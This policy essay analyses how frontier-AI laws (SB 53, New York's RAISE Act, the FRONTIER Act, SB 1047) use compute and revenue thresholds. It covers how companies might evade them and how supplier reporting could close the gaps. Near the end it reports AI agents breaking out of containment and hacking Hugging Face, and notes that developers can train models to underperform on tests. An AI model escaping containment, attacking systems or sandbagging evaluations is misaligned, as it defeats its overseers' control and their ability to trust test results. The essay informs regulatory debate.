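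The long window makes it hard to stay below the threshold by timing revenue. Under the state laws, a company could put off becoming large for a year by delaying some invoices from December to January. Under the federal bill, the same delay would keep that revenue out of the total for only a month. After the bill's first year, a developer that crossed the middle threshold would have 90 days to publish its safety framework.

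The U.S. House of Representatives text counts as spending any amount "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. An accountant may spread the cost of a $900 million chip purchase over several years, but the bill would count the development share at once. The definition covers more than frontier models, so a group that also develops driverless cars would have to include that work.

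The list does not include running finished models for customers. Many companies use the same chips for training and for serving customers, so they would have to divide the cost between the two. A developer just above the middle tier's $1 billion threshold could try to drop below it by assigning more of its chips to serving customers. Ball's draft bill has a similar weakness because it counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and development.

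### Revenue counts together, but computing does not

The previous section's example assumed that Company A and Company B had no ties. Suppose instead that one holding company owns both and the group earns $2 billion a year. Company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and passes it to Company B, which adds another 6 × 10^25.

The group's $2 billion in revenue is four times the states' threshold, but the revenue test may never apply. It applies only after a person has crossed the compute threshold, and neither law expressly adds affiliates' operations together when measuring compute. If Company A and Company B each count only their own operations, neither is a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act has the same structure.

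A regulator would have good arguments in reply. Under the broad reading of the modification clause, Company B would have to count Company A's operations regardless of who owned the two companies. The regulator could also pursue the holding company as the person that "has trained" the model. If the holding company planned the project and gave each subsidiary its part, it trained the model in the same sense that a property developer who hires bricklayers builds a house.

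The companies can point to the law's wording in response. Legislators wrote "together with its affiliates" into the definition of a large frontier developer but left it out of the definition of a frontier developer a few lines earlier, and courts often infer that such a difference is deliberate. A judge might still prefer the law's evident purpose, but a legislature shouldn't rely on that to enforce its main threshold.

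New York closes much of the gap by including groups "acting in concert" in its definition of "person". If Company A and Company B follow a shared plan, they could count as a single person that has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That person would be a frontier developer, and the group's $2 billion would make it a large frontier developer.

The phrase is easiest to apply inside a corporate group, where a common owner's instructions are evidence of a common plan. It is harder to apply elsewhere because the act doesn't say how much cooperation counts as acting in concert. Two companies that sign an agreement to train a model jointly would presumably qualify. A company that sells chips to a laboratory, knowing what they are for, presumably would not, since otherwise every such supplier would be counted together with its customers. Research partnerships in which one firm provides data and early training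 and another finishes the model fall between these cases. The act also doesn't say which member of a group must file the reports and which must pay the fine.

California has no such wording. SB 53's definitions section defines neither "person" nor "control", so a court would rely on general California law and the ordinary meaning of the words. A company is plainly a person, but it is far from obvious that two companies count as a single person. California's legislators had included groups acting in concert in SB 1047 a year earlier, so a defence lawyer would argue that they knew how to cover such groups and chose not to in SB 53.

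A legislature could remedy this in a few words by defining a frontier developer as a person who, "together with its affiliates", has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The definition would need to make clear that the threshold applies to each model, not to the group's combined training. Otherwise, a conglomerate whose subsidiaries had separately trained twelve models at 10^25 operations each would reach 1.2 × 10^26 without having trained anything near the frontier. The European Commission's guidelines have a similar effect because they count the work that others do on a provider's behalf.

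### Three ownership cases

Even a well-written affiliate rule depends on what "control" means, and neither state defines the term. Ball's draft defines it much as American banking law does. Under the draft, one entity controls another if it holds at least 25% of the voting interests, has the right to appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise exercises "a controlling influence".

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $80 million a year, and an investor with $3 billion in revenue owns part of it. If the two are affiliates, the laboratory is a large frontier developer in both states and must write and follow a safety framework. Otherwise, it has only the basic duties.

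**A wholly owned subsidiary** is the easy case, because the laboratory is large and the investor controls it under any definition. Moving it under a new shell company would change nothing, because the investor would still control it indirectly. The only doubt concerns the FRONTIER Act, which leaves out direct ownership, apparently through a drafting error.

A test based on majority ownership, such as the 50% rule that American export officials wrote for the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, would miss an investor that owns 40% of a company and controls its board. The state laws almost certainly cover this investor, since someone who can choose most of the directors can decide what the company does. The investor meets Ball's definition of control in two ways, through its votes and through the board.

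If the investor keeps its 40% but appoints only three of seven directors, control under the state laws would instead depend on facts such as whether the other shareholders are scattered and whether the investor can veto the budget. Under Ball's 25% line, the investor would still have control. But a venture fund with 26% of ten unrelated startups would also control all ten, making each an affiliate of the others. Their revenues and spending would count together even if the fund had no say in how any of them trained its models.

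An investor might own 20% of a laboratory and also be its only supplier of computing, under an exclusive contract. Because the stake is below 25% and the investor does not control the board, only the "controlling influence" part of Ball's definition could apply. Under the state laws, the outcome depends entirely on the word they leave undefined.

A laboratory that can buy computing from only one company depends heavily on that company, but the company does not necessarily control it. That would depend on the contract's terms. If the supplier merely delivers chip-hours at an agreed price, the two are probably separate. If it can approve or refuse particular training runs, see the results first and block the laboratory from raising money elsewhere, a regulator could make a strong case for control. New York might also reach the supplier without proving control, by showing that the two companies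 trained the model in concert.

The last case is the hardest to decide and perhaps the most useful to a developer that wants to stay below a threshold, since a contract can transfer considerable influence without any change in share ownership. New York will require large developers to disclose their main owners, but a laboratory that considers itself independent of its supplier, and therefore small, would not have to file. The state's regulators could address this with a rule listing the contract terms they regard as control. They could then set a higher ownership threshold than Ball's and avoid treating every company in a fund's portfolio as one group.

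### Developers with money but few sales

Critics object that revenue is a poor measure of an AI developer. A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. In California and New York, it would have only the basic duties, however much it spent. The affiliate rule would change this only if an investor controlled the laboratory.

The FRONTIER Act's spending test doesn't solve this, because a developer must also meet the revenue test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a research-stage company could spend well over $10 billion and remain outside the top tier. He wants Congress to put a developer in that tier if it meets either test.

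King's change would cover the laboratory, but it would also cover companies for which AI is a sideline. The table applies four tests to three hypothetical developers. Each has trained one model above 10^26 operations, and its yearly figures have stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | FRONTIER Act with King's change | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
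| Research laboratory: no revenue, $4 billion a year on AI | Basic duties | Basic duties | Top tier | Covered |
| Growing laboratory: $200 million revenue, $400 million on AI | Basic duties | Middle tier | Middle tier | Covered |
| Retail chain: $40 billion revenue, $150 million on AI | Large developer | Basic duties | Top tier | Not covered |

Under King's version, the retail chain would face the same outside assessment as the leading AI companies, despite spending less than a twentieth of the top tier's $10 billion. The governor's working group had warned California that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss small firms with influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and bring in huge companies from other industries that were only exploring AI. Business groups quoted this warning in arguing against SB 53.

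A spending test with no revenue condition, like Ball's, avoids the second error and part of the first. It covers the laboratory with investors and no customers, but not the retail chain. It would miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many such firms, rules for the largest developers would no longer be enough, and they have no good answer for the smaller ones. California's legislators also acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that a new law may then be necessary.

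Ball's test also needs a better way to measure spending. It counts spending that a company recognises under standard American accounting rules, and the duty to publish a safety framework begins only 120 days after the company's audited accounts show that it has crossed the threshold. An annual audit can appear months after the money is spent. The FRONTIER Act's monthly count, which doesn't depend on how accountants classify a payment, would be faster and harder to manipulate. A legislature could combine the trigger from Ball's draft with the counting method from the federal bill.

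Neither text deals clearly with computing that a developer receives rather than buys. A supplier might invest in a laboratory by giving it $600 million of chip time in return for shares. It is debatable whether the laboratory has then "paid or incurred" anything, and a group that wanted to keep the laboratory's spending low would argue that it had not. SB 1047 avoided the problem by valuing a model's computing at the average market price of cloud services, whatever the developer had paid. The same method would work for a company's total spending if the regulator could find out how much computing the laboratory had used.

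## The case for reports from developers and from suppliers of computing power

A regulator can value a laboratory's computing at market prices only if it knows how much computing the laboratory used. Similarly, it needs to know the compute used at every stage of training to apply a cumulative count, and the names of a company's owners to apply an affiliate rule. In the United States, a developer can often keep both kinds of information private. Supporters of reporting duties argue that a threshold will be effective only if officials regularly receive developers' computing budgets, training plans and owners' names, and can check them against someone else's records.

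The best source of records of computing use is usually the company that rented out the chips, because it has to know how many hours to bill. Governments already rely on airlines to check passengers' identities and on banks to report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for suppliers of computing power, in addition to developers' own duties.

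### Training plans in advance

The United States came close to regular reporting in 2024. Executive Order 14110 had told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent those companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have made the reports quarterly.

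Under the proposal, any American person or company that planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months would have had to notify the bureau. So would anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, the top speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. The bureau would then have sent questions about training plans, security, safety tests, and who owned and held the model's weights, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The answers about weights would have helped detect company splits, because they could have shown that one company was training a model that another owned.

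Advance plans would also have helped show a developer's intent, which can affect its status under the California and New York laws. A plan filed before the run began would be good evidence of that intent.

A company that had once reported and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in writing every quarter for seven quarters. In California and New York, a developer that decides it is below the threshold files nothing. The written confirmations would have given officials a specific false statement to pursue if they later learned that the company had lied. But a company that had never reported would not have had to confirm anything.

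The proposal also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as engineers usually count them. The state laws leave this question open, and a developer that counted the pair as one would halve its total. The proposal did less to address divided training, because its trigger was a single run above 10^26 operations. Company A and Company B, with 6 × 10^25 operations each, could both have argued that they had no such run to report.

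The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies at first and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours on average, or two months of one employee's time. Some supporters wanted the rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a register of large collections of chips (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). The channel and the register would have given officials information that did not depend on the company's own account.

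The quarterly reports never began. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*) as a proposal that the department has not finalised. The bureau drew its power to demand the information from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. A later administration could therefore require the reports without a new AI statute, as long as Congress keeps that law in force. However, Heim and colleagues doubt that the act is enough for permanent oversight, because it provides for assessments of industry but no clear way to check what companies say.

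Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. Developers book computing long in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The provider must also record the model's training compute in technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand, and it risks a fine if it supplies false information. These requirements go further than either state law. But the notice still relies on the provider's own estimate, and the Act does not require cloud companies to report how much computing their customers use.

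### How a developer can move its cost figure

A budget in dollars is harder to check than a count of operations, because a developer may have several defensible prices for the same computing. For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) included a $100 million cost condition that relied on average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

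On H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $139 million. At $1.40 it costs $97 million, and a model just over 10^26 operations escapes the bill. The two prices are only illustrations, but any price below $1.44 gives the same result. The assumed efficiency changes the cost too:

| Share of top speed | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $1.40 an hour |
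|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 79 million | $159 million | $111 million |
| 40% | 69 million | $139 million | $97 million |
| 50% | 56 million | $111 million | $78 million |

A developer could have chosen the lower price without lying. Customers who commit to a year's rental usually pay less per hour than those who rent by the day, and the bill did not specify which contracts to include in the average. The word "reasonably" would have given a court some control, since a developer could hardly defend the cheapest of twenty quotes as an average. But a developer that concluded it was below the threshold would have had no duty to send anyone its calculation.

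Falling prices would also have weakened the law over time. At $1 per chip-hour and 40% efficiency, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition alone would have determined which models the law covered.

The bill capped the fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute. That clause also used average market prices but left out the words about the developer's own assessment, so a court could have calculated the cost itself. A legislature could treat the threshold the same way by having a regulator publish a reference price each quarter. Developers would then report the chip type and number of chip-hours, which a supplier can confirm from its bills.

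### What New York will learn about owners

Officials need to know who owns two companies to tell from computing records that they are related. New York will collect some ownership information under section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

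The New York State Senate's text requires the developer to list every name under which it does business. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. The difference may matter less than it seems, because American securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes.

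The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. Requiring renewal after a change of owner helps against a developer that trains a model and then moves it to a friendly company. The five-year history could reveal an owner that sold its stake shortly before the filing.

New York's 5% threshold will produce more names than the usual American test for a beneficial owner. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) summarises the Treasury's rule for company ownership reports as covering anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. New York has no equivalent test for control. Its list would include the investor in the last section who owned 20% of a laboratory and was its only supplier of computing, but not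 the contract that gave the investor influence. An exclusive supplier with no shares wouldn't appear on the list.

The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The attorney general's larger fines might also apply, since the main penalty clause covers a large developer that fails to transmit a required document. A lawyer quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expects the department to enforce the filing and fee rules vigorously. California requires no such statement, according to the same article.

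The main weakness of section 1428 is that only developers already classed as large must file. That classification depends on the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a developer that hides its link to a rich parent can appear small and avoid filing the form that would reveal the parent. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. A competitor or journalist could notice if a well-known laboratory were missing from it, but the list would not help with an obscure company.

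New York's office could try to reduce the problem with a rule requiring every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to name its owners and affiliates. The act lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It probably could not require the same of a company that claims to be below 10^26 operations, because the act applies only to frontier models. Officials would need to get information about those companies from someone else.

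### What suppliers would have to record

Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check and keep records on any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have had to establish who the customer was, its business purpose, how it was paying and from which account. It would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, and repeat the check each time the customer returned for that much computing power. The operator would have had to log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, keep records of all these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request.

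These are know-your-customer checks, like those a bank makes before it opens an account. The payment record might be the most useful part for detecting a shell company. Such a company can supply a valid name and address, but if its sister company pays the bill, the record shows the link. But the section did not require the operator to ask who owned the customer, and it allowed corporate contact details in place of an individual's, so a shell company with its own bank account would probably have passed.

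The section also covered too few suppliers. It defined a computing cluster as a set of connected machines with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the cluster reaches 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster a quarter of that size, with some 25,000 H100s, could train a covered model in about 116 days, yet its operator would have had no duty to check its customers. Heim and colleagues say the similar threshold in Executive Order 14110 would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models. Their example is a cluster of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. At the 34% efficiency they assume, it would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, although its top speed is only about 6 × 10^19 operations per second. Lawmakers could close this gap by setting the threshold according to how long a developer would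 be willing to wait, or by basing the duty on the total computing a customer rents.

Egan and Heim take the second approach. They wrote before SB 1047 existed, partly in response to Chinese companies' use of American chips through the cloud, but their scheme would also apply to domestic customers. Because suppliers bill by the chip-hour, they can estimate how many operations each customer runs from its bill, without seeing code or data. When a customer approached the threshold, the supplier would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask for the general purpose of the work, and find out whether the customer was renting the computing power to someone else. A customer with unclear funding might have to explain where the money came from or lose access.

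Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. On a cluster at SB 1047's capacity threshold, a customer aiming for 10^26 operations would trigger the first warning after about 14 days and the second after 23. That would leave less than six days before the customer crossed the threshold, which is too little time to seriously investigate who owns a company. Egan and Heim reply that suppliers will normally know much earlier, because a customer can't order thousands of scarce chips without negotiating a contract. The warnings are mainly for customers whose use grows unexpectedly.

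*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version, which would require suppliers to refuse computing power above the threshold to anyone they had not verified. This check would be harder to ignore than a record that officials might never request.

Penalties would also need to be large enough for suppliers to take the checks seriously. Egan and Heim point out that from 1972 to 1985, American officials did not enforce the reporting duties in an early anti-money-laundering law, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a supplier's first violation at $50,000, which is trivial beside a $139 million rental contract.

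### Comparing the two sets of figures

Supplier records are most useful when officials can compare them with a developer's own report. In the scheme Heim and colleagues describe, a developer would tell its supplier what it had used the chips for, such as several small models instead of one large one. The supplier would check this against its own data and alert the regulator of any mismatch.

The supplier could estimate how much computing a customer used from chip-hours and an assumed efficiency. This requires only billing data, which the customer would find hard to falsify. The supplier could also use hardware measurements, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed.

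Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but reports 9 × 10^25. At 40% efficiency, the training took about 83 million chip-hours, but a run of the reported size would have taken only 62.5 million. The developer has to explain the other 21 million. It could say that it used them for experiments or for serving customers, or that its chips ran at only 30% of their top speed, in which case 83 million chip-hours would produce the 9 × 10^25 operations it reported. The supplier's bill cannot disprove either explanation. Hardware measurements could disprove the second, but disproving the first depends on whether the supplier can distinguish training from other work.

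An honest developer will also pay for more computing than its training run uses. Egan and Heim estimate that, including trials and refinements, a developer may use two to four times as much computing as the training alone. A company that trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations could therefore have paid for between 8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26. If officials treated every bill for more than 10^26 operations as a violation, they would accuse many developers that were well below the threshold.

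The supplier's figure is more reliable as an upper limit. If all the computing a developer rented or owned adds up to less than 10^26 operations, the developer cannot have trained a model above the threshold unless it started from someone else's model. If the total is higher, officials have a good reason to ask for a breakdown. When a developer uses several suppliers, someone must add up their figures. Egan and Heim suggest that suppliers share information, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict this. Suppliers could avoid the problem by reporting to a government office that adds up the figures itself.

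### The federal proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024, eight months before it proposed requiring reports from developers, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The proposal (Department of Commerce, 2024) relied partly on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, and partly on President Biden's order on AI. The requirement would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

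Cloud companies would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The duty would have applied when the company had "knowledge" of such a transaction. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability. Officials could have inferred that awareness from wilful blindness, so a supplier could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not asking.

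The proposal was both too broad and too narrow for enforcing AI thresholds. It would have required checks on every foreign customer, including those renting a single server for a website. Heim and colleagues report criticism that such checks would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make American suppliers less competitive. The checks would have burdened small companies as well as Amazon and Microsoft. In its response to the proposal, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade body i2Coalition describes most of its members as small or medium-sized businesses.

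An American developer that rented computing power through several American shell companies would have faced no checks. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend extending the checks to domestic customers who use computing power on a frontier scale.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version is known. Revoking Biden's order removed the direct basis for the reports on AI training but did not affect the 2021 order on customer identity. Federal export rules on remote access to advanced chips are meant instead to limit Chinese companies' use of those chips.

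### Trade secrets and privacy

A training plan that a company files six months ahead could show its rivals how much it is spending on its next model and roughly when to expect it. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. Supporters reply that regulators already handle such secrets. The Defense Production Act would have barred officials from publishing the reports unless the president found that secrecy harmed national defence.

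New York's protection is less complete. The RAISE Act exempts safety-incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the state's public-records law, but the exemption doesn't mention ownership statements. If the state's office plans to ask for computing budgets, the legislature should first make clear that they are confidential.

Suppliers may be a greater threat to developers' secrets than officials are. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out chips and build their own AI models. If a developer had to tell its supplier what it planned to train, as Heim and colleagues suggest, it might be informing a competitor. It would be safer if the developer sent its plan to the regulator and the supplier sent only the customer's identity and chip-hours. The regulator would then have to compare the two reports itself, which would require more technical staff.

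The privacy objection concerns what officials might ask for next. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that American rules could raise constitutional problems if they gave the government access to encrypted customer data or forced suppliers to build the means to decrypt it. Lu compares this to the long dispute over "backdoors" in encrypted products. The objection is much weaker for billing records, because suppliers already hold them and American courts have traditionally given less protection to records that a customer has shared with a business.

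But officials often cannot tell from billing records what a customer did, as the example of the missing 21 million chip-hours shows. They would then be tempted to demand more, as Lu fears. Heim and colleagues say that suppliers should not inspect customers' code or data, and hope that "confidential computing" will help. This technology runs a program in a protected part of a chip and could let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as the amount of computing it used, without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet fully tested it for this purpose. A legislature should therefore limit suppliers' reports to identity, payment and usage, and require a court order for anything further.

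The objection that reporting would cost too much is easier to answer, because only a few companies rent enough computing power to approach 10^26 operations. Critics fear a bureaucracy like the one in American finance, where institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, according to figures Egan and Heim cite. Banks, however, have to check millions of ordinary customers.

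### Developers' own data centres and foreign suppliers

Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres, so no outside supplier can contradict what they report. Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have had little effect in these cases, because the duties it set for operators concerned their customers. Egan and Heim suggest extending the checks to in-house computing by having the company monitor its own use and keep the same records.

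This would create a record, but no independent party would verify it. Heim and colleagues warn that a supplier has an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports when it belongs to the developer or has a large financial stake in it. They recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for suppliers. A register of chip sales would also help by showing how many chips a company owned, and therefore the most computing it could have done. To evade the rules, however, these developers would have to keep internal records that many engineers could recognise as false, and the revenue tests would almost certainly class them as large anyway.

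The opposite problem arises when a developer rents chips from a foreign company over which American officials have no authority. If only one country imposes checks, customers who value secrecy can move their work elsewhere, and honest suppliers lose business. Egan and Heim want the United States to agree common standards with countries that have many data centres. Heim and colleagues also consider allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that adopt such checks. They admit this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies keep their lead in making chips.

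A developer's own reporting duty does not depend on where the chips are. The 2024 developer proposal covered American companies' foreign branches, and New York's law applies to a model that operates in the state even if its developer trained it abroad. When the chips are abroad, officials lose the supplier's confirmation of the developer's report. They could recover some of it by requiring developers to file invoices for computing they rent abroad and by treating a missing invoice as a separate violation. A developer could still forge the invoices or persuade a foreign supplier to falsify them, but officials could then prosecute it for fraud without first settling how to count training compute.

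## The case against relying on compute thresholds

Sceptics doubt that compute thresholds are worth defending, even though cumulative counts, affiliate rules and supplier reports would make them harder to evade. They argue that computing power is a poor guide to danger, that it becomes a worse guide as training methods improve, and that publishing any threshold gives companies a reason to find ways to stay under it.

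### From computing power to danger

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good stand-in for risk, and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Governor Newsom raised a similar doubt when he vetoed SB 1047 that September. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 legal critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, recounts his objection that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

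*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds but accepts that compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk". It links compute to risk in three steps: more compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means greater abilities, and greater abilities usually mean more risk. Many experiments support the first step. The second is weaker, because some abilities appear suddenly as the error falls, and performance on a few tasks has even got worse. The third depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

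Lawmakers can partly answer Newsom's point about specialised models by setting a lower threshold for models in dangerous fields. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. But this approach works only for dangers that lawmakers have foreseen.

### How a fixed number ages

In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball described a dilemma for lawmakers. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies, and lawmakers come under pressure to raise it. But developers learn to get more from each operation, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those the old one covered. Ball thought compute thresholds were adequate for getting the few largest companies to talk to the government, but not for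 lasting regulation.

Published estimates suggest how fast this happens. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so a run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about half that in 2026. The effect of better methods is larger and less certain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is r, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need

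10^26 ÷ r^t

after t years. At the slowest rate, the requirement falls to 10^25 in just over two years. At the fastest, it takes less than seven months. Even at the slowest rate, abilities that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when that threshold first appeared, would take about 3 × 10^24 now, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

That calculation matters less if the threshold is only meant to identify the leading developers, because they could spend their savings on larger training runs and stay above it. But on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released this year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some used considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other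 later training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

The sceptics' best evidence is that the compute threshold missed some models although nobody had divided a company or misreported a figure. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer under California law, but it owes no public report on its models below that line.

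McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, and that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". This example is less clear because the phrase may refer to how serious an incident must be rather than how much computing the model had used.

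Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than those of most rivals. On Barnett's figures, this change would offset at most about two years of progress. A regulator would then have to lower the threshold again, and American law makes that difficult. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases, but the threshold would need to fall if methods keep improving.

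### Designing around the number

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect that some developers might train only up to the threshold. They worry that the resulting models would be more prone to error and bias than if training had continued, so a safety law would make products less safe. They also think a threshold could push research towards designs that need little computing, whether or not those designs are safer.

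Heim and Koessler reply that, with a given method, a developer that cuts compute also makes the model less capable and so less risky. That is true of large cuts, but the loss from small ones is trivial. The formula that Pistillo and Villalobos used to set their fine-tuning trigger implies that cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 raises the prediction error by about 1.6%, less than the 2% they thought a researcher could reliably detect. A developer near the threshold can therefore stay below it with almost no loss of capability. But any fixed threshold has this defect, and the harm is limited because a developer that wants a much better model must still cross it.

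Ball also objected that publishing the threshold at which suppliers check customers gives customers a reason to split their computing jobs among suppliers. Ball feared that decentralised training, which spreads one run across several data centres, would make this easier, but conceded that it might never work across different companies' facilities. Counting each customer's compute across suppliers would remove the advantage of staying below the threshold at each one.

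### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters answer that a compute threshold doesn't need to measure danger accurately if regulators use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler compare such thresholds to American environmental rules, under which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then study the site in depth. The EU similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although a large platform isn't necessarily harmful.

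They conclude from this that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. California's basic tier fits this principle because it requires little more than a short report and notice of incidents. SB 1047 fitted less well because crossing its thresholds directly triggered requirements for yearly outside audits and a means of shutting the model down. The EU also attaches heavier duties, but it lets a developer argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

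A filter also spares small firms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from soon after Newsom's veto, argues that without one, regulators would have to run slow and costly tests on every new model. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not. Other simple measures have their own problems. For instance, nobody can count a model's users until after its release.

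The defence is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers only have to complete some paperwork. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to examine further. In 2024 the Transformer essay could state that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure makes that pattern a risky basis for a threshold of 10^26. The filter argument now supports a lower threshold with light duties, and perhaps a revenue or spending test to exclude small firms.

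Heim and Koessler's advice on what to count is also out of date. They recommended measuring only the first stage of training because fine-tuning added little to the total, at most 14% in the ordinary cases they knew. Yet they cited estimates that later improvements could raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A regulator that followed their advice would leave out much of what now makes models capable.

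### Testing abilities directly

Newsom wanted lawmakers to consider whether to "evaluate the system's actual risks" regardless of cost or computing. A law could, for example, cover any model that passes a test of skill at hacking or designing biological weapons. Efficient training would not exempt a model from such a law, because the test measures what the model can do.

But a developer can influence a test score more easily than a count of operations. It can choose which tests to run, give the model too little time or too few tools, or train it to do badly on particular questions. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might lower its model's score on one benchmark without greatly reducing the model's real abilities. An evaluator therefore has to draw out the model's best performance, fine-tuning it first if necessary. A developer also can't test a model until it exists, so tests come too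 late to guide security during training.

An outside tester would remove some of the developer's choices. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a November announcement of expert recommendations, calls for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. A proposed California ballot measure would combine an ability threshold, set by a state commission, with thresholds that companies would have to meet for factors such as valuation, capital raised or spending, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The commission could change its tests when developers learned to pass or fail them at will, though it would need expert staff and access to unreleased models.

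### Designating models and naming companies

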